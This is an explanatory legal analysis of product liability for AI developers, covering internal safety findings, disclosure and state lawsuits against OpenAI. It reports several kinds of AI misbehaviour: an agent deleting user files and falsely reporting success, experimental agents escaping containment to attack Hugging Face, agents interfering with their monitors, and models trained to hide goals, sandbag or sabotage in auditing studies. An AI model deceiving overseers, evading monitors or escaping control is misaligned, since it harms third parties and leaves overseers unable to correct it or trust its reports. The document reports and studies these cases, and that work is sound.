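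Fraud is harder to prove. A buyer who claims fraudulent concealment must generally show that the seller had a duty to disclose a fact and intended to deceive her, and that she would have acted differently if she had known the fact. California courts may find a duty to disclose when a seller alone knows an important fact that the buyer cannot discover. The memo would help to prove such a duty, but it would not prove that anyone at the developer meant to deceive customers, especially if the sales staff had never heard of it. The agent's false report of success would add little, because the developer did not intend its agent to lie.

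California juries can award punitive damages, which are meant to punish the defendant, if there is clear and convincing evidence of malice, oppression or fraud. Malice includes despicable conduct in conscious disregard of other people's safety. When the defendant is a company, an officer, director or managing agent must have taken part in the wrongdoing or approved it. Simpson was the president of his company, so his letters were the kind of evidence this rule requires. A memo that never left an interpretability team would not be enough, so the rule may give executives a reason not to ask what their researchers have found.

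A claimant who seeks punitive damages also has to reopen the question of what the company knew. Schachtman Law's *Tort Law's Sleight of Hand*, a commentary critical of *Beshada*, describes an asbestos trial in which the claimant's lawyers gave up the advantage of the *Beshada* rule to seek punitive damages. The jury found for the manufacturer. This is only one verdict, but it shows the risk of making the defendant's knowledge the main issue.

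### The Third Restatement

The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and professors, sided with *Feldman* in its revised summary of product liability law, the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998). Under the Restatement, a manufacturer remains strictly liable for manufacturing flaws, such as a cracked bottle. For designs and warnings, the manufacturer is liable only for foreseeable risks, and the claimant should prove that the relevant manufacturing community knew or should have known of the risk.

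The Institute also kept the duty to test established in *Borel* and treats a seller as knowing whatever reasonable testing would have revealed, so a developer gains nothing by skipping an obvious test. The reference to a manufacturing community creates the same doubt about a private memo as the wording in *Anderson*. But the drafters used it to limit liability for risks that nobody could foresee, and a company can foresee a risk that its own researchers have documented.

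A Restatement binds a court only if the court adopts it. California has kept its consumer expectations test, which the Institute rejected as an independent test for design defects. A claimant in California can therefore win some design cases that she would lose in a state that follows the Third Restatement.

### Whether an AI agent is a product

Strict product liability applies only to products, which in American law have traditionally meant tangible goods. The European Union's 2024 Directive defines software as a product, but judges in the United States have had to decide case by case whether it is one.

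Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026*, a guide for lawyers, reports that a federal court in Florida allowed a strict liability design claim against an AI chatbot to proceed in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025). The judge rejected the company's general argument that software cannot be a product, but distinguished defects in the app from the ideas its chatbot expressed. That distinction favours a claimant whose files were deleted by an agent, because she is complaining about what the software did to her laptop. The ruling does not bind California's courts, and it decided only that the claim could go ahead.

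California judges also face the question of whether social media features are products. SCOCAblog's commentary *The platform is the product* argues that they should count as products and says the courts must choose a direction. In March 2026 a California jury found Meta and YouTube liable for addictive design features, but the verdict was in negligence, which does not require a product.

The issue also matters to the families suing OpenAI over deaths they blame on ChatGPT. A San Francisco court coordinated twelve cases against the company in February 2026, according to the National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026). The proceeding is named *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (Superior Court of California, 2026), but coordination only determines how the courts will manage the lawsuits, not whether ChatGPT is a product. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their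 Chatbots* (2026) explains that the claimants in one of the cases rely on the safety an ordinary customer would expect. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* (2026) reported that the families were still pursuing their claims in San Francisco at the start of December.

### The three variants in California

Suppose the user lives in California and buys the agent there in January 2027. California courts generally do not use product liability to compensate purely financial losses, so she would first have to persuade the judge, as she would not in Europe, that her photographs and household papers were property even though they existed only as data. If she succeeds and the judge treats the agent as a product, she has a good claim for defective design under the consumer expectations test in all three variants. That claim does not depend on what the developer or its competitor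 knew.

Her other claims do depend on knowledge. In variant A, she should win on the missing warning, because the developer knew of the risk and told nobody. If the judge thinks that only the scientific community's knowledge counts, she can still claim negligence. For punitive damages, she would need evidence that senior managers knew about the memo and consciously disregarded the danger.

In variant B, the warning claim probably fails because the developer did not know of the competitor's finding and the finding was not generally recognised. The user might obtain the competitor's research, since California procedure, unlike Article 9 of the European Directive, lets her demand documents from companies that are not parties to the lawsuit. The research would help her only if it showed that a competent developer could have found the pattern with methods available to everyone. The developer's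 own monitoring logs might be more useful to her. If they recorded similar deletions between January and June, she could argue in negligence that the developer should have warned existing customers by then. The *Feldman* judges recognised such a duty for dangers that a manufacturer discovers after a sale.

In variant C, the warning claim should succeed if the developer's method was public, because the risk was then knowable through established science. If the method was private, the claim is weaker, because a technique that only one company has is not generally recognised knowledge. The user would then do better to argue that the developer was negligent in not using it. A jury would weigh the cost of running the method against the danger of giving an untested agent access to people's files. The developer's best answer would be that nothing had suggested this behaviour and that it could not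 run every possible test.

If the judge decides that the agent is a service, the user loses her strict liability claims, including the one that does not depend on knowledge. Her negligence claim would probably still succeed in variant A and fail in variant B, unless the developer had enough warning from the logs. In variant C, the jury would have to decide whether a reasonable developer would have run the test.

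## What AI developers can find that outsiders cannot

The three variants of the deleted-files case assume that a developer can find a dangerous pattern in its own model that outside scientists would miss. If university researchers could find such patterns just as easily, published research would soon include the findings in any internal memo, and courts would seldom have to decide whether the memo counts as part of the state of scientific knowledge.

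A customer can send a model text and read its replies, in a chat window or through an API, the interface that programmers use. The developer also has the training data, records of how people use the model, and the weights, which are the billions of numbers produced by training that determine how the model responds. Some companies release their weights, but the developers of the strongest models keep theirs private.

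### A model with a planted objective

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic tested how much this access matters. They trained a version of Claude, Anthropic's model, to pursue a goal its users would not want, and asked four teams that did not know the goal to investigate the model.

The goal was to please reward models, the automatic graders that score a model's answers during training. VentureBeat's *Anthropic researchers forced Claude to become deceptive* reports that the researchers taught Claude that such graders have 52 particular biases, all of them invented. For example, the graders supposedly preferred recipes that contain chocolate, whatever the dish, and Python variable names in camelCase, although Python programmers normally use snake_case. The researchers then trained the model to conceal the goal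 when asked about it, so a user might get a soup recipe with chocolate in it and be unable to find out why by asking.

Three teams received the weights and a sample of the training data, and all three found the goal. The fourth team had only API access and did not find it despite extensive efforts. Marks told VentureBeat that such audits take teams of people a few days.

One method succeeded because the model had learned to conceal its hidden goal only when it answered as the assistant. When the researchers made it write the user's next message instead, it sometimes revealed the goal. The researchers also used sparse autoencoders, tools that break a model's internal activity down into features that people can interpret. Some features linked to the hidden goal became active even when the question was innocuous. The memo in variant A describes a similar finding.

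With only four teams, the result could be due to chance. If access had made no difference and exactly one team had to fail, it would have been the API team a quarter of the time. The three successful teams had both the weights and the training data, so their success does not show which of the two they needed. Anthropic's July 2025 follow-up, *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, suggests that they needed both. The researchers gave the same puzzle to an AI agent that could chat with the model, inspect its internal computations with interpretability tools and search its training data. The interpretability tools and the data search were key to solving it.

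Even with these tools, the agent found the goal in only 13% of attempts, partly because it tended to fixate on its first theory. Running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised the success rate to 42%.

These figures matter for variant C, in which the developer had a suitable method and did not use it. Suppose it had run an agent like this once and found nothing. If it had initially put the chance of a hidden flaw at 50%, that result should have lowered its estimate only to about 47%, even assuming that the agent never raises a false alarm. One clean audit is therefore poor evidence that a defect was undiscoverable. The defence depends on whether the defect *could* be discovered, so a method that works about one time in eight may well suffice if the developer can afford to run it fifty times.

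### How planted flaws differ from natural ones

Researchers plant flaws in a model so that they can score auditors against a known list. No such list exists for a commercial model, so nobody knows how many flaws an audit has missed.

But a planted flaw may be unusually easy to find. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) points out that training a model to do one particular thing changes a small part of its internal workings in a way researchers can easily interpret. A flaw that emerges during ordinary training may be spread more widely through the model.

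It may also be unusually hard to find, because the researchers trained the model to hide it. An agent that learned to delete files because of a faulty grading script has had no such training. The two differences have opposite effects, and it isn't clear which is larger. Participants in an auditing game also have good reason to expect that something is hidden, while a team checking a product before release may have no particular reason to look for deleted files.

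Marks's experiment is therefore good evidence that a developer can sometimes find what a capable outside team misses, but much weaker evidence that a particular defendant would have found a particular defect. An expert witness would need results from the defendant's own model to prove that.

### When more access did not help

In a larger test, Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, a model whose weights are public, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as inventing citations or quietly favouring Russia's interests. An AI agent investigated each version 16 times with each set of tools and could make up to ten guesses about its hidden behaviour at the end of each run.

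| What the agent could use | Runs in which it identified the behaviour |
|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus changing the model's internal activity to make it more honest | 22.3% |
| Chat, plus writing the start of the model's replies, with a second AI to vary the prompts | 51.6% |
| Chat, plus making the model write the user's messages, with a second AI to vary the prompts | 53.2% |
| Chat, plus making the model continue plain text, with a second AI to vary the prompts | 58.0% |

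None of the three best tools examined the model's internals. Tools that did examine them helped with some versions, but on the versions trained most strongly against confessing, they were on average slightly worse than chat alone. This is evidence that a developer's interpretability team will not always be ahead of everyone else.

A person with an ordinary chat window could not have used the three best tools either, since they require control over the exact text the model processes. A developer that runs its model on its own servers can decide whether customers get that control. But when the agent had to think up its own prompts for these tools, it did no better than with chat. The improvement came from combining control with many varied attempts, and an outside laboratory can supply only the attempts.

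In another case, one version of the model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that returned the expected test answers. The agent had the right clue from a sparse autoencoder, which picked out features connected with competitive programming, but it asked general questions about puzzles and coding and never found the cheating. This is the difficulty of inference that Jane Stapleton described. A developer's records might contain such a clue for months before anyone sees what it means.

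Auditors can do worse than guessing even with very deep access to a model. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest between researchers from the UK's AI Security Institute, the research organisation FAR.AI and Anthropic. One team prepared five models, two of which deliberately performed below their ability in tests. The other team spent 160 person-hours examining the models and could read their internal computations. It correctly identified one underperformer, missed the other and wrongly flagged the remaining three models. With another 80 hours and permission to train the models further, it classified two of the five correctly.

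The extra training brought out the hidden abilities, but it sometimes improved the honest models too, so it was better at removing the problem than at identifying it. Developers always have the access needed to train their models, but the AI Security Institute added that outside testing organisations do not always get it.

A developer that wants to play down an internal warning could cite the three false accusations, which support the distinction the Australian trial judge in the Vioxx case drew between a signal and a discovery. But the auditors faced opponents who had deliberately made the honest models look suspicious, and a developer examining its own product normally has no such opponent.

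### Usage records

A developer also knows what people use its model for. Anthropic's staff use Claude to write research code and monitor other AI agents. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (January 2026), Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues tested whether the company's audits would detect a model that sabotaged this work. They trained three saboteurs that deleted data or broke code during internal Anthropic tasks but generally behaved well elsewhere. An auditor then had two hours to tell them apart from two harmless models, helped by an automated agent that had produced about 2,100 test conversations.

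The auditor got all five right. The researchers concluded that it should be difficult to tell such saboteurs from harmless models without data from the relevant kind of work, which outsiders would not have had. The test was fairly easy in other respects, because nobody had trained the saboteurs to evade an audit and they also misbehaved in some coding tasks unrelated to Anthropic.

The automated agent alone identified only one of the three saboteurs. It almost always marked individual bad conversations correctly, but lost this evidence when it summarised thousands of conversations in one report. The human auditor found the other two saboteurs by reading the conversations with the worst scores. A developer's managers could similarly have a reassuring summary while the underlying files contain plain evidence of a defect. If a company's files count as accessible to it, so do the conversations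 in them, even if nobody has read them.

Outsiders know what the task looks like for a consumer product such as the photo-sorting agent, but the developer can observe the agent at work many more times. Suppose the agent deletes the wrong files in one job out of 5,000. A university laboratory that runs 500 tests has about a 10% chance of seeing this happen at least once. A developer whose customers run a million jobs can expect about 200 cases, which it can find if it keeps logs and has some way to recognise a wrong deletion.

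More realistic tests do not always reveal more faults. In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources* (March 2026), Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger gave an auditing agent the instructions, tools and code from real deployments. Their measure of how well the test conversations passed for real ones rose from 4.6% to 32.8%, but the rate at which the models cheated did not change significantly. At least on cheating, an outsider with less realistic tests would have reached much the same answer.

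### What developers publish

Developers publish a lot of this research. Anthropic released an open copy of the model with the hidden objective, built on Llama, along with its training data. Sheshadri and colleagues released their 56 models, and Taylor and colleagues released theirs. Developers also sometimes test each other's products. Bloomberg Law's *Rivals OpenAI, Anthropic Team Up for Research on AI Model Safety* (2025) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had spent part of that summer testing each other's public models for problems that the developer's own tests might have missed, and that both had written about it on their blogs.

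Most of these publications concern methods, or models that researchers built to study. Companies more often publish only summaries of their findings about the models they use and sell. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models, reviewed part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and noted that the company relied substantially on unpublished evidence. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists internal tests of research ability, internal monitoring and a staff survey, all of which Anthropic had only summarised.

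Outsiders cannot calculate what share of a developer's safety research is public, because they cannot count the findings it never wrote up for publication. A developer that publishes many papers may still leave many findings unpublished.

Published methods can still count against a developer in court, because variant C does not excuse a developer for not having used one. Even if only the developer's own staff can apply a method to the model, the developer has a weak argument that the method enables nobody to find a defect. Suppose engineers have published an X-ray test that reveals cracks in turbine blades. An engine maker could not call the cracks undiscoverable just because its customers are not allowed to take the engine apart, since the test was known and the maker could use it on the blades.

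A lack of access therefore helps a defendant less than a lack of knowledge. Most of the experiments so far concern access. In two cases from late 2026, outsiders lacked the knowledge itself because the people who had it decided not to publish it.

### What METR saw at Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR staff studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they put in the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing power and staffing. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or three times.

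Readers could see these conclusions but not most of the reasons for them. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic's reason was to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR had agreed that Anthropic could redact material, but kept the right to disclose that redactions had been made and whether important findings depended on the missing material. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and cautioned that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

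This evidence would seldom matter to an injured customer, because research speed is not a product defect. But the same arrangement could easily cover evidence of a defect. If METR had found, while working at a developer, that an agent deletes files its users want to keep, only the developer and METR would have the evidence, and METR could not share it.

Such evidence would remain inaccessible to a competitor, because a few evaluators bound by confidentiality are not an "information circuit" in Tesauro's sense. But METR's published conclusion would be accessible, and it would give a competitor with a similar agent a reason to test its own product, even without the evidence. On Tesauro's view, one such opinion could defeat the defence.

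The developer that supplied the evidence would be in the same position as in variant A, except that in practice there would now be outside witnesses to what it knew and when. A published table of withheld evidence would also help a claimant name the documents she wants when asking a court for a disclosure order.

Comparing a company's public and private documents can show what the public ones leave out. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic told the public in August that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, which METR read, the company's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report.

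Anthropic's public statement was consistent with its central estimate but left out the uncertainty, which mattered because the company had a threshold at about that point. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risks from the models of the time were low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. A court that relied only on the public report would have thought Anthropic was more certain than it was.

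Other companies have such arrangements too. Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report* contains METR's announcement that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had let it test internal models and review non-public evidence. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies could then approve which non-public evidence METR released. At least one outside organisation has therefore seen safety evidence from four of the largest developers that other scientists have not seen.

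### The withheld cryptographic weaknesses

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced in a joint statement that, while testing unreleased models, researchers at each company had independently discovered weaknesses in some cryptographic methods on which the internet relies. These flaws are mathematical and have always existed, but the companies do not consider them an immediate threat to the public.

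The companies reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They restricted access to the findings and are not publishing their methods or the exact dates of discovery. Anthropic withheld evidence from METR's readers to avoid helping competitors, but here the reason is security. An attacker could use a full description straight away, whereas banks, phone makers and governments need months or years to replace their cryptography.

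The public has received only a general warning. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) notes that neither company named an affected algorithm. Three days before the companies' statement, three federal bodies, including the National Security Agency, had announced that American companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in current use. The three bodies saw no immediate and widespread threat, but in its own notice that day, the NSA called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems that protect sensitive information.

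Anthropic had been much more open in July with *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), which described improved attacks on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and on a shortened version of the widely used cipher AES. Neither attack affected any system in use. Two cases do not establish a policy, but the more a finding matters to products people already own, the stronger the reason to keep it secret, which is awkward for product liability.

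Two developers and a government hold the December findings, and most of the companies whose products may be affected have no connection with any of the three. Suppose a manufacturer sells a home storage drive in the European Union in January 2027. The drive uses a digital signature to check that software updates are genuine. An intruder exploits one of the secret weaknesses, installs a false update and wipes the owner's photographs. The manufacturer had no lawful way to read the findings, so they were as inaccessible to it as the competitor's research was to the developer in variant B, even though three organisations held them instead of one.

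However, the manufacturer could read the government's warning, so the owner could argue that the manufacturer knew some current cryptography was unsafe. The owner could add that the companies had described the new post-quantum standards, which US officials want everyone to adopt, as unaffected. The manufacturer would answer that it could not find out whether its own signature method was among the weak ones. That answer is probably good enough in January. It becomes less convincing with time, because under the 2024 Directive the relevant period continues while the manufacturer can still update the drive. The answer fails once somebody names the algorithm.

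Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI could give that answer about its own product. Both companies plan to move their systems to the new cryptography in the first half of 2027, with critical systems finishing earlier. If one of their consumer products still relied on an affected method in the meantime, and an intruder used the weakness to destroy a customer's data, the company would be asking a court to disregard what its own researchers had found. It would have a good reason for not publishing the finding, but that would not explain why the product still relied on the method.

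Two companies separately found the same kind of weakness within months of each other, so a third developer with a comparable model would struggle to show in its defence that nobody could have found it. Both companies pointed out that laboratories outside the United States are doing such research too. A maker of storage drives, however, has no comparable model. Until such models or the methods are available outside the laboratories, the two discoveries prove only that a few companies could find the weakness.

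## Internal findings in the state lawsuits against OpenAI

Anthropic and OpenAI could choose what to tell the public about the cryptographic weaknesses. Anyone who sues a developer over what it knew usually has to start with what the company has published and what its staff have told journalists or other courts. Working from such sources, Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026 over harm it blames on ChatGPT, and California sued in November after experimental OpenAI agents broke into another company's systems. Both states allege that OpenAI knew of the danger, but neither has yet proved it.

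### What Florida says OpenAI knew

In a *Complaint* (2026) filed by its Attorney General's Office, Florida sues five OpenAI companies and their chief executive, Sam Altman. It alleges that ChatGPT has encouraged suicide, helped people plan violence and made teenagers dependent on it. Four of the ten counts concern unfair or deceptive trade practices. The other six are negligence, gross negligence, strict liability for defective design, strict liability for failure to warn, fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance.

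*Attorney General James Uthmeier files first nation state led lawsuit against OpenAI*, a press release from the Florida Attorney General's Office, accuses OpenAI of "suppressing internal safety warnings". The complaint mostly describes executives who heard warnings and overruled them, or who misled the board about safety reviews. The state pleads everything except the defendants' public statements "upon information and belief", which means it believes these allegations but does not claim to know them first-hand.

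| When | What Florida alleges | Source the state cites |
|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | Altman told the board that a safety panel had approved features of GPT-4, but it had not approved all of them | None for this passage |
| 2023 | OpenAI knew that its models might give advice on committing crimes | OpenAI's published technical report on GPT-4 |
| 2023 | Altman said that legal advice had excused a model from safety review, but the company's top lawyer did not know where he had got that idea | *The New Yorker* |
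| By November 2023 | Chief scientist Ilya Sutskever told the board in memos that Altman had deceived executives and directors about safety procedures | Mainly Sutskever's deposition |
| Spring 2024 | OpenAI tested GPT-4o for one week instead of months, and Altman overruled staff who wanted more time | A press report quoting an employee on the rushed launch |
| By May 2024 | Jan Leike, who led a safety team, emailed the board that safety came third, after products and research | *The New Yorker*, and a public post by Leike |
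| April 2025 | OpenAI admitted that GPT-4o's answers had become "overly supportive but disingenuous" | OpenAI's blog |

Much of this comes from a single *New Yorker* article of April 2026, based on interviews with more than a hundred people. The article is also Florida's source for the claim that OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to a team working on misalignment but delivered 1% to 2%. A magazine article is enough to start a lawsuit, but at trial the state would generally need the emails themselves or testimony from the people involved. The state is in a better position with Sutskever's memos because he has already answered questions about them under oath in other litigation.

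### A rushed test is not a finding

Only two entries in the table describe how a model behaved, and both come from documents OpenAI published. The rest describe how the company tested its models and who overruled whom. Florida cites no red-team result, interpretability finding or monitoring log that OpenAI had kept private.

The allegation about GPT-4o therefore resembles variant C, in which the developer had a way to find the defect and did not use it. If OpenAI cut months of testing to a week to launch a day before Google, a jury could easily call that negligent. But longer testing might not have revealed the behaviour that hurt people. Florida would need an expert to name a test that was available in spring 2024 and show what it would have found. OpenAI's admission about GPT-4o's flattering answers doesn't show what testing could have found before the launch, since the company published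 it a year later.

Section 768.1257 of the Florida Statutes requires juries in design cases to consider the state of the art of scientific and technical knowledge when the manufacturer made the product. OpenAI could hardly argue that the risk of ChatGPT giving advice on crimes was unknown to science, because it had described that risk itself in 2023. It might have a better argument about the claim that ChatGPT weakens its users' thinking, because most of the studies Florida cites on that point appeared in 2025 or 2026, after the launch of GPT-4o. Those studies could still count against the models OpenAI released later. If OpenAI's usage data had shown the effect earlier, Florida would be in the position of the user in variant A, but Florida cites no such data.

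Florida also relies on Altman's remarks that AI could end humanity, alleging in its design count that he knew of this danger and released ChatGPT anyway. The remarks are weak evidence of the defects in the case, because a person can worry about extinction without having a specific reason to suspect that a chatbot will encourage a distressed teenager to harm himself. Florida's argument about alternative designs has a similar weakness. The state says OpenAI could have made a safer product by listening to its scientists and keeping its safety teams, but these are management practices, and the state still has to explain how the safer chatbot would have been designed.

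The evidence about executives may matter more for penalties. The warnings described in the complaint allegedly reached the chief executive or the board, unlike a memo circulated only within an interpretability team. Florida can seek up to $10,000 for each willful violation of its consumer law, and a violation is willful if the company knew or should have known that its conduct was unfair or deceptive. The state also reserves the right to seek punitive damages.

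OpenAI has not addressed what it knew in its public responses. The ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO* reports that a spokesperson said the company was adding protections for minors, including a tool that predicts a user's age. News Times' *People are getting hurt OpenAI sued by Florida over alleged safety risks* (2026) quotes an earlier OpenAI statement about the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, which features in the complaint: "ChatGPT is not responsible for this terrible crime". The Florida Attorney General's Office was conducting a separate criminal investigation in June. Boone's *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026) reports that at least eight states were suing OpenAI over ChatGPT by mid-November, and reports no ruling in any of these cases.

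### What California says was foreseeable

California's case began with an incident that did not involve customers. In July 2026, OpenAI was running agents on experimental models in a research environment meant to contain them. Hundreds of these agents reached the public internet and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The attack lasted about two and a half days, according to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*. OpenAI says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it days later.

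California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November. He alleges that the company violated the state's Unfair Competition Law, partly by misleading people about its safeguards, and that its testing is a public nuisance, meaning that it unreasonably endangers the community. Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026) reports that the state wants a court order barring the practices, and wants the defendants to give up the profits from them and each pay $2,500 per violation.

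Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". He alleges that OpenAI had warned of AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade and knew that its models sometimes take destructive or deceptive actions to finish a task. The company builds protections into its public models, but he says it deliberately leaves them out of some experiments. He also says that in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs that agents had already escaped.

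OpenAI had actual knowledge if it ignored the signs, but constructive knowledge at most if it missed them. The difference could matter for the nuisance claim. In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), a case about lead paint, a California appeal court required proof that the manufacturers had actually known of the hazard when they promoted the paint. That requirement may not extend to a company's own experiments, but it gives the state a reason to allege that OpenAI acted "knowingly".

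OpenAI also told the attorney general that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. This would be strong evidence if many of the incidents happened before the attack and people at OpenAI knew about them. Incidents that happened or came to light afterwards would show that the danger was widespread, but nobody could have learned of the danger from them in July. Bot Mutiny's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Attack* (2026) notes that the *Guardian*, which reported the figure, did not explain what the incidents were.

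OpenAI had not told the agents to attack anyone, so it might argue that the attack was beyond its control. Bonta rejected that argument in advance, saying that the people who create and operate such machines must accept responsibility for them (Wells, 2026, *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public*). A court could agree with him without deciding whether anyone foresaw this particular attack, if it finds that letting such agents escape was likely to harm outsiders.

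### OpenAI's reports as evidence against it

Some of California's evidence comes from OpenAI's own publications. In early October, OpenAI reported that agents it used internally had been able to interfere with the systems monitoring them. A month later, it published research finding that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. Boone reports that Bonta cites both in the lawsuit. A defendant can't easily dispute its own statements, and the state did not need a court order to get them.

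Both reports appeared after the attack, so they do not by themselves prove what OpenAI knew in July. The October report would be better evidence of that if it described findings staff made before the attack. Either way, the reports support the state's request for a court order, because the request depends on whether the danger continues.

The state had little else from inside the company. Bonta had subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of September, as his office announced in *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026). He alleges that OpenAI answered with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri says the company has engaged constructively with Bonta's office and published detailed technical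 and independent reports since the attack.

Employees are another possible source, as they were for Florida. After the attack, a group of state attorneys general called on OpenAI to protect staff from retaliation for reporting unlawful or harmful conduct, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office (*Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*).

California used OpenAI's two reports within weeks of their publication, which gives developers another reason to keep such findings private. But keeping them private is also risky in this case. Bonta treats OpenAI's lack of transparency as a reason for the court to step in, and he compares the company's reassuring statements with what he says it was doing. Under the Unfair Competition Law, a company can be liable for a statement that is likely to mislead the public, even if it didn't intend to mislead anyone.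 A private finding that contradicts a public promise is about the best evidence a claimant could have, even if no outside scientist could have known of it. A developer that kept its bad results private while still promising strict oversight would therefore be more exposed to liability than one that published them, if the state eventually got the documents.

### "Every major AI lab"

Pusateri's main reply was that the lawsuit appears to single out OpenAI over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. This may help OpenAI on the question of blame. A judge deciding whether its testing was unreasonable will probably want to know how other developers test, and may hesitate to punish one company for failing to solve a problem that nobody has solved. But companies can still be liable for a failure they share. In *Borel*, the six asbestos manufacturers were all liable although none had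 studied the workers who installed their insulation.

The same reply makes it harder for OpenAI to argue that the attack was unforeseeable. If every major lab had identified the problem before July, OpenAI had too. If the other labs had published their findings, the risk would also have counted in Europe as part of the state of scientific knowledge, and in California as "known or knowable", which is the test for missing warnings. On this point, OpenAI would have done better to say that the attack surprised the whole industry.

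But Pusateri was speaking in November and did not say when the labs had identified the challenge. He was also talking about misaligned behaviour in general, and an engineer may know that agents sometimes cheat on tests without suspecting that hundreds of them will attack another company.

Earlier in November, four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, making allegations that bear on both points. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) alleges that, after the July attack, several of these companies were reportedly investigating dozens, then hundreds, then thousands of cyberattacks and similar events in which models had acted without human control. In one of its examples, an Anthropic model sent a false report to the Philadelphia police.

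If these allegations are accurate, OpenAI is right that it was not alone. But they concern investigations that began after July, so they don't show that the companies knew about the incidents before then, though they may show that the companies could have known. If investigators found the older incidents by searching the companies' existing logs, a claimant could argue that the same search would have worked in June. The companies would answer that nobody had a reason to look before the Hugging Face attack.

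### Models that nobody had released

Bonta said that OpenAI had "knowingly tested a dangerous product", according to Bot Mutiny, but he did not plead product liability, probably because nobody had put the experimental models on the market. Strict product liability applies to companies that supply products to others, and the defect normally has to exist when the product leaves the manufacturer's hands. Florida alleges that ChatGPT is defective when it leaves OpenAI's control and reaches users. Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), filed for a private claimant in the same San Francisco court, also pleads strict liability for defective design and missing warnings.

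Suppose a car company is testing a prototype, and it crashes through the fence of the test track into a neighbour's house. The neighbour can sue for negligence, or perhaps argue that the testing is so dangerous that the company must pay even if it was careful. Product liability is a poor fit because the company was still testing the car and had not sold it to anyone. California allows injured bystanders as well as customers to sue the maker of a defective product, so it would not matter much that the neighbour was not a customer.

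European law leads to a similar result. Under the 2024 Directive, a manufacturer is not liable if it neither placed the product on the market nor put it into service. But putting a product into service includes its first use in the European Union in the course of a commercial activity. A developer that lets an unreleased agent do routine paid work in its Paris office may therefore have put it into service, while one that only runs experiments there has a better argument that it has not. Hugging Face could not claim compensation under the Directive in either case, because only individuals can.

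When product liability does not apply, the injured party usually has to prove negligence, and the developer can no longer argue that a court should disregard its private findings. If a developer's staff had recorded ten escapes by agents before an escaped agent damaged a stranger's computer, those records would be central evidence.

Such notes could also matter later in a product case. If a developer released an agent based on one of its experimental models and the agent broke into a customer's home server, the earlier escapes would have given the developer a specific reason to suspect that this might happen. The developer would reply that it had added safeguards before release, as Bonta accepts OpenAI does with its public models. The customer would then need the developer's own test results for those safeguards, which may well be unpublished.

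## Laws that make developers disclose safety findings

California, New York and the European Union have passed laws that make developers publish some of their safety findings and send others to a public authority. Legislators mainly wanted to prevent catastrophes and did not have product liability in mind. But a published finding is accessible to every other producer, so these laws also affect what a court can count as part of the state of scientific knowledge.

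### Who must disclose what

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It covers companies that train general-purpose models with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. Most of its duties apply only to companies with annual revenue above $500 million.

New York's RAISE Act closely follows SB 53 because the state rewrote it before its effective date. The governor signed the new version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The text is in the New York State Senate's *An act to amend the general business law* (2026). EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* reports that large developers must register by 1 January 2027, when the law takes effect. Illinois has a similar law, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

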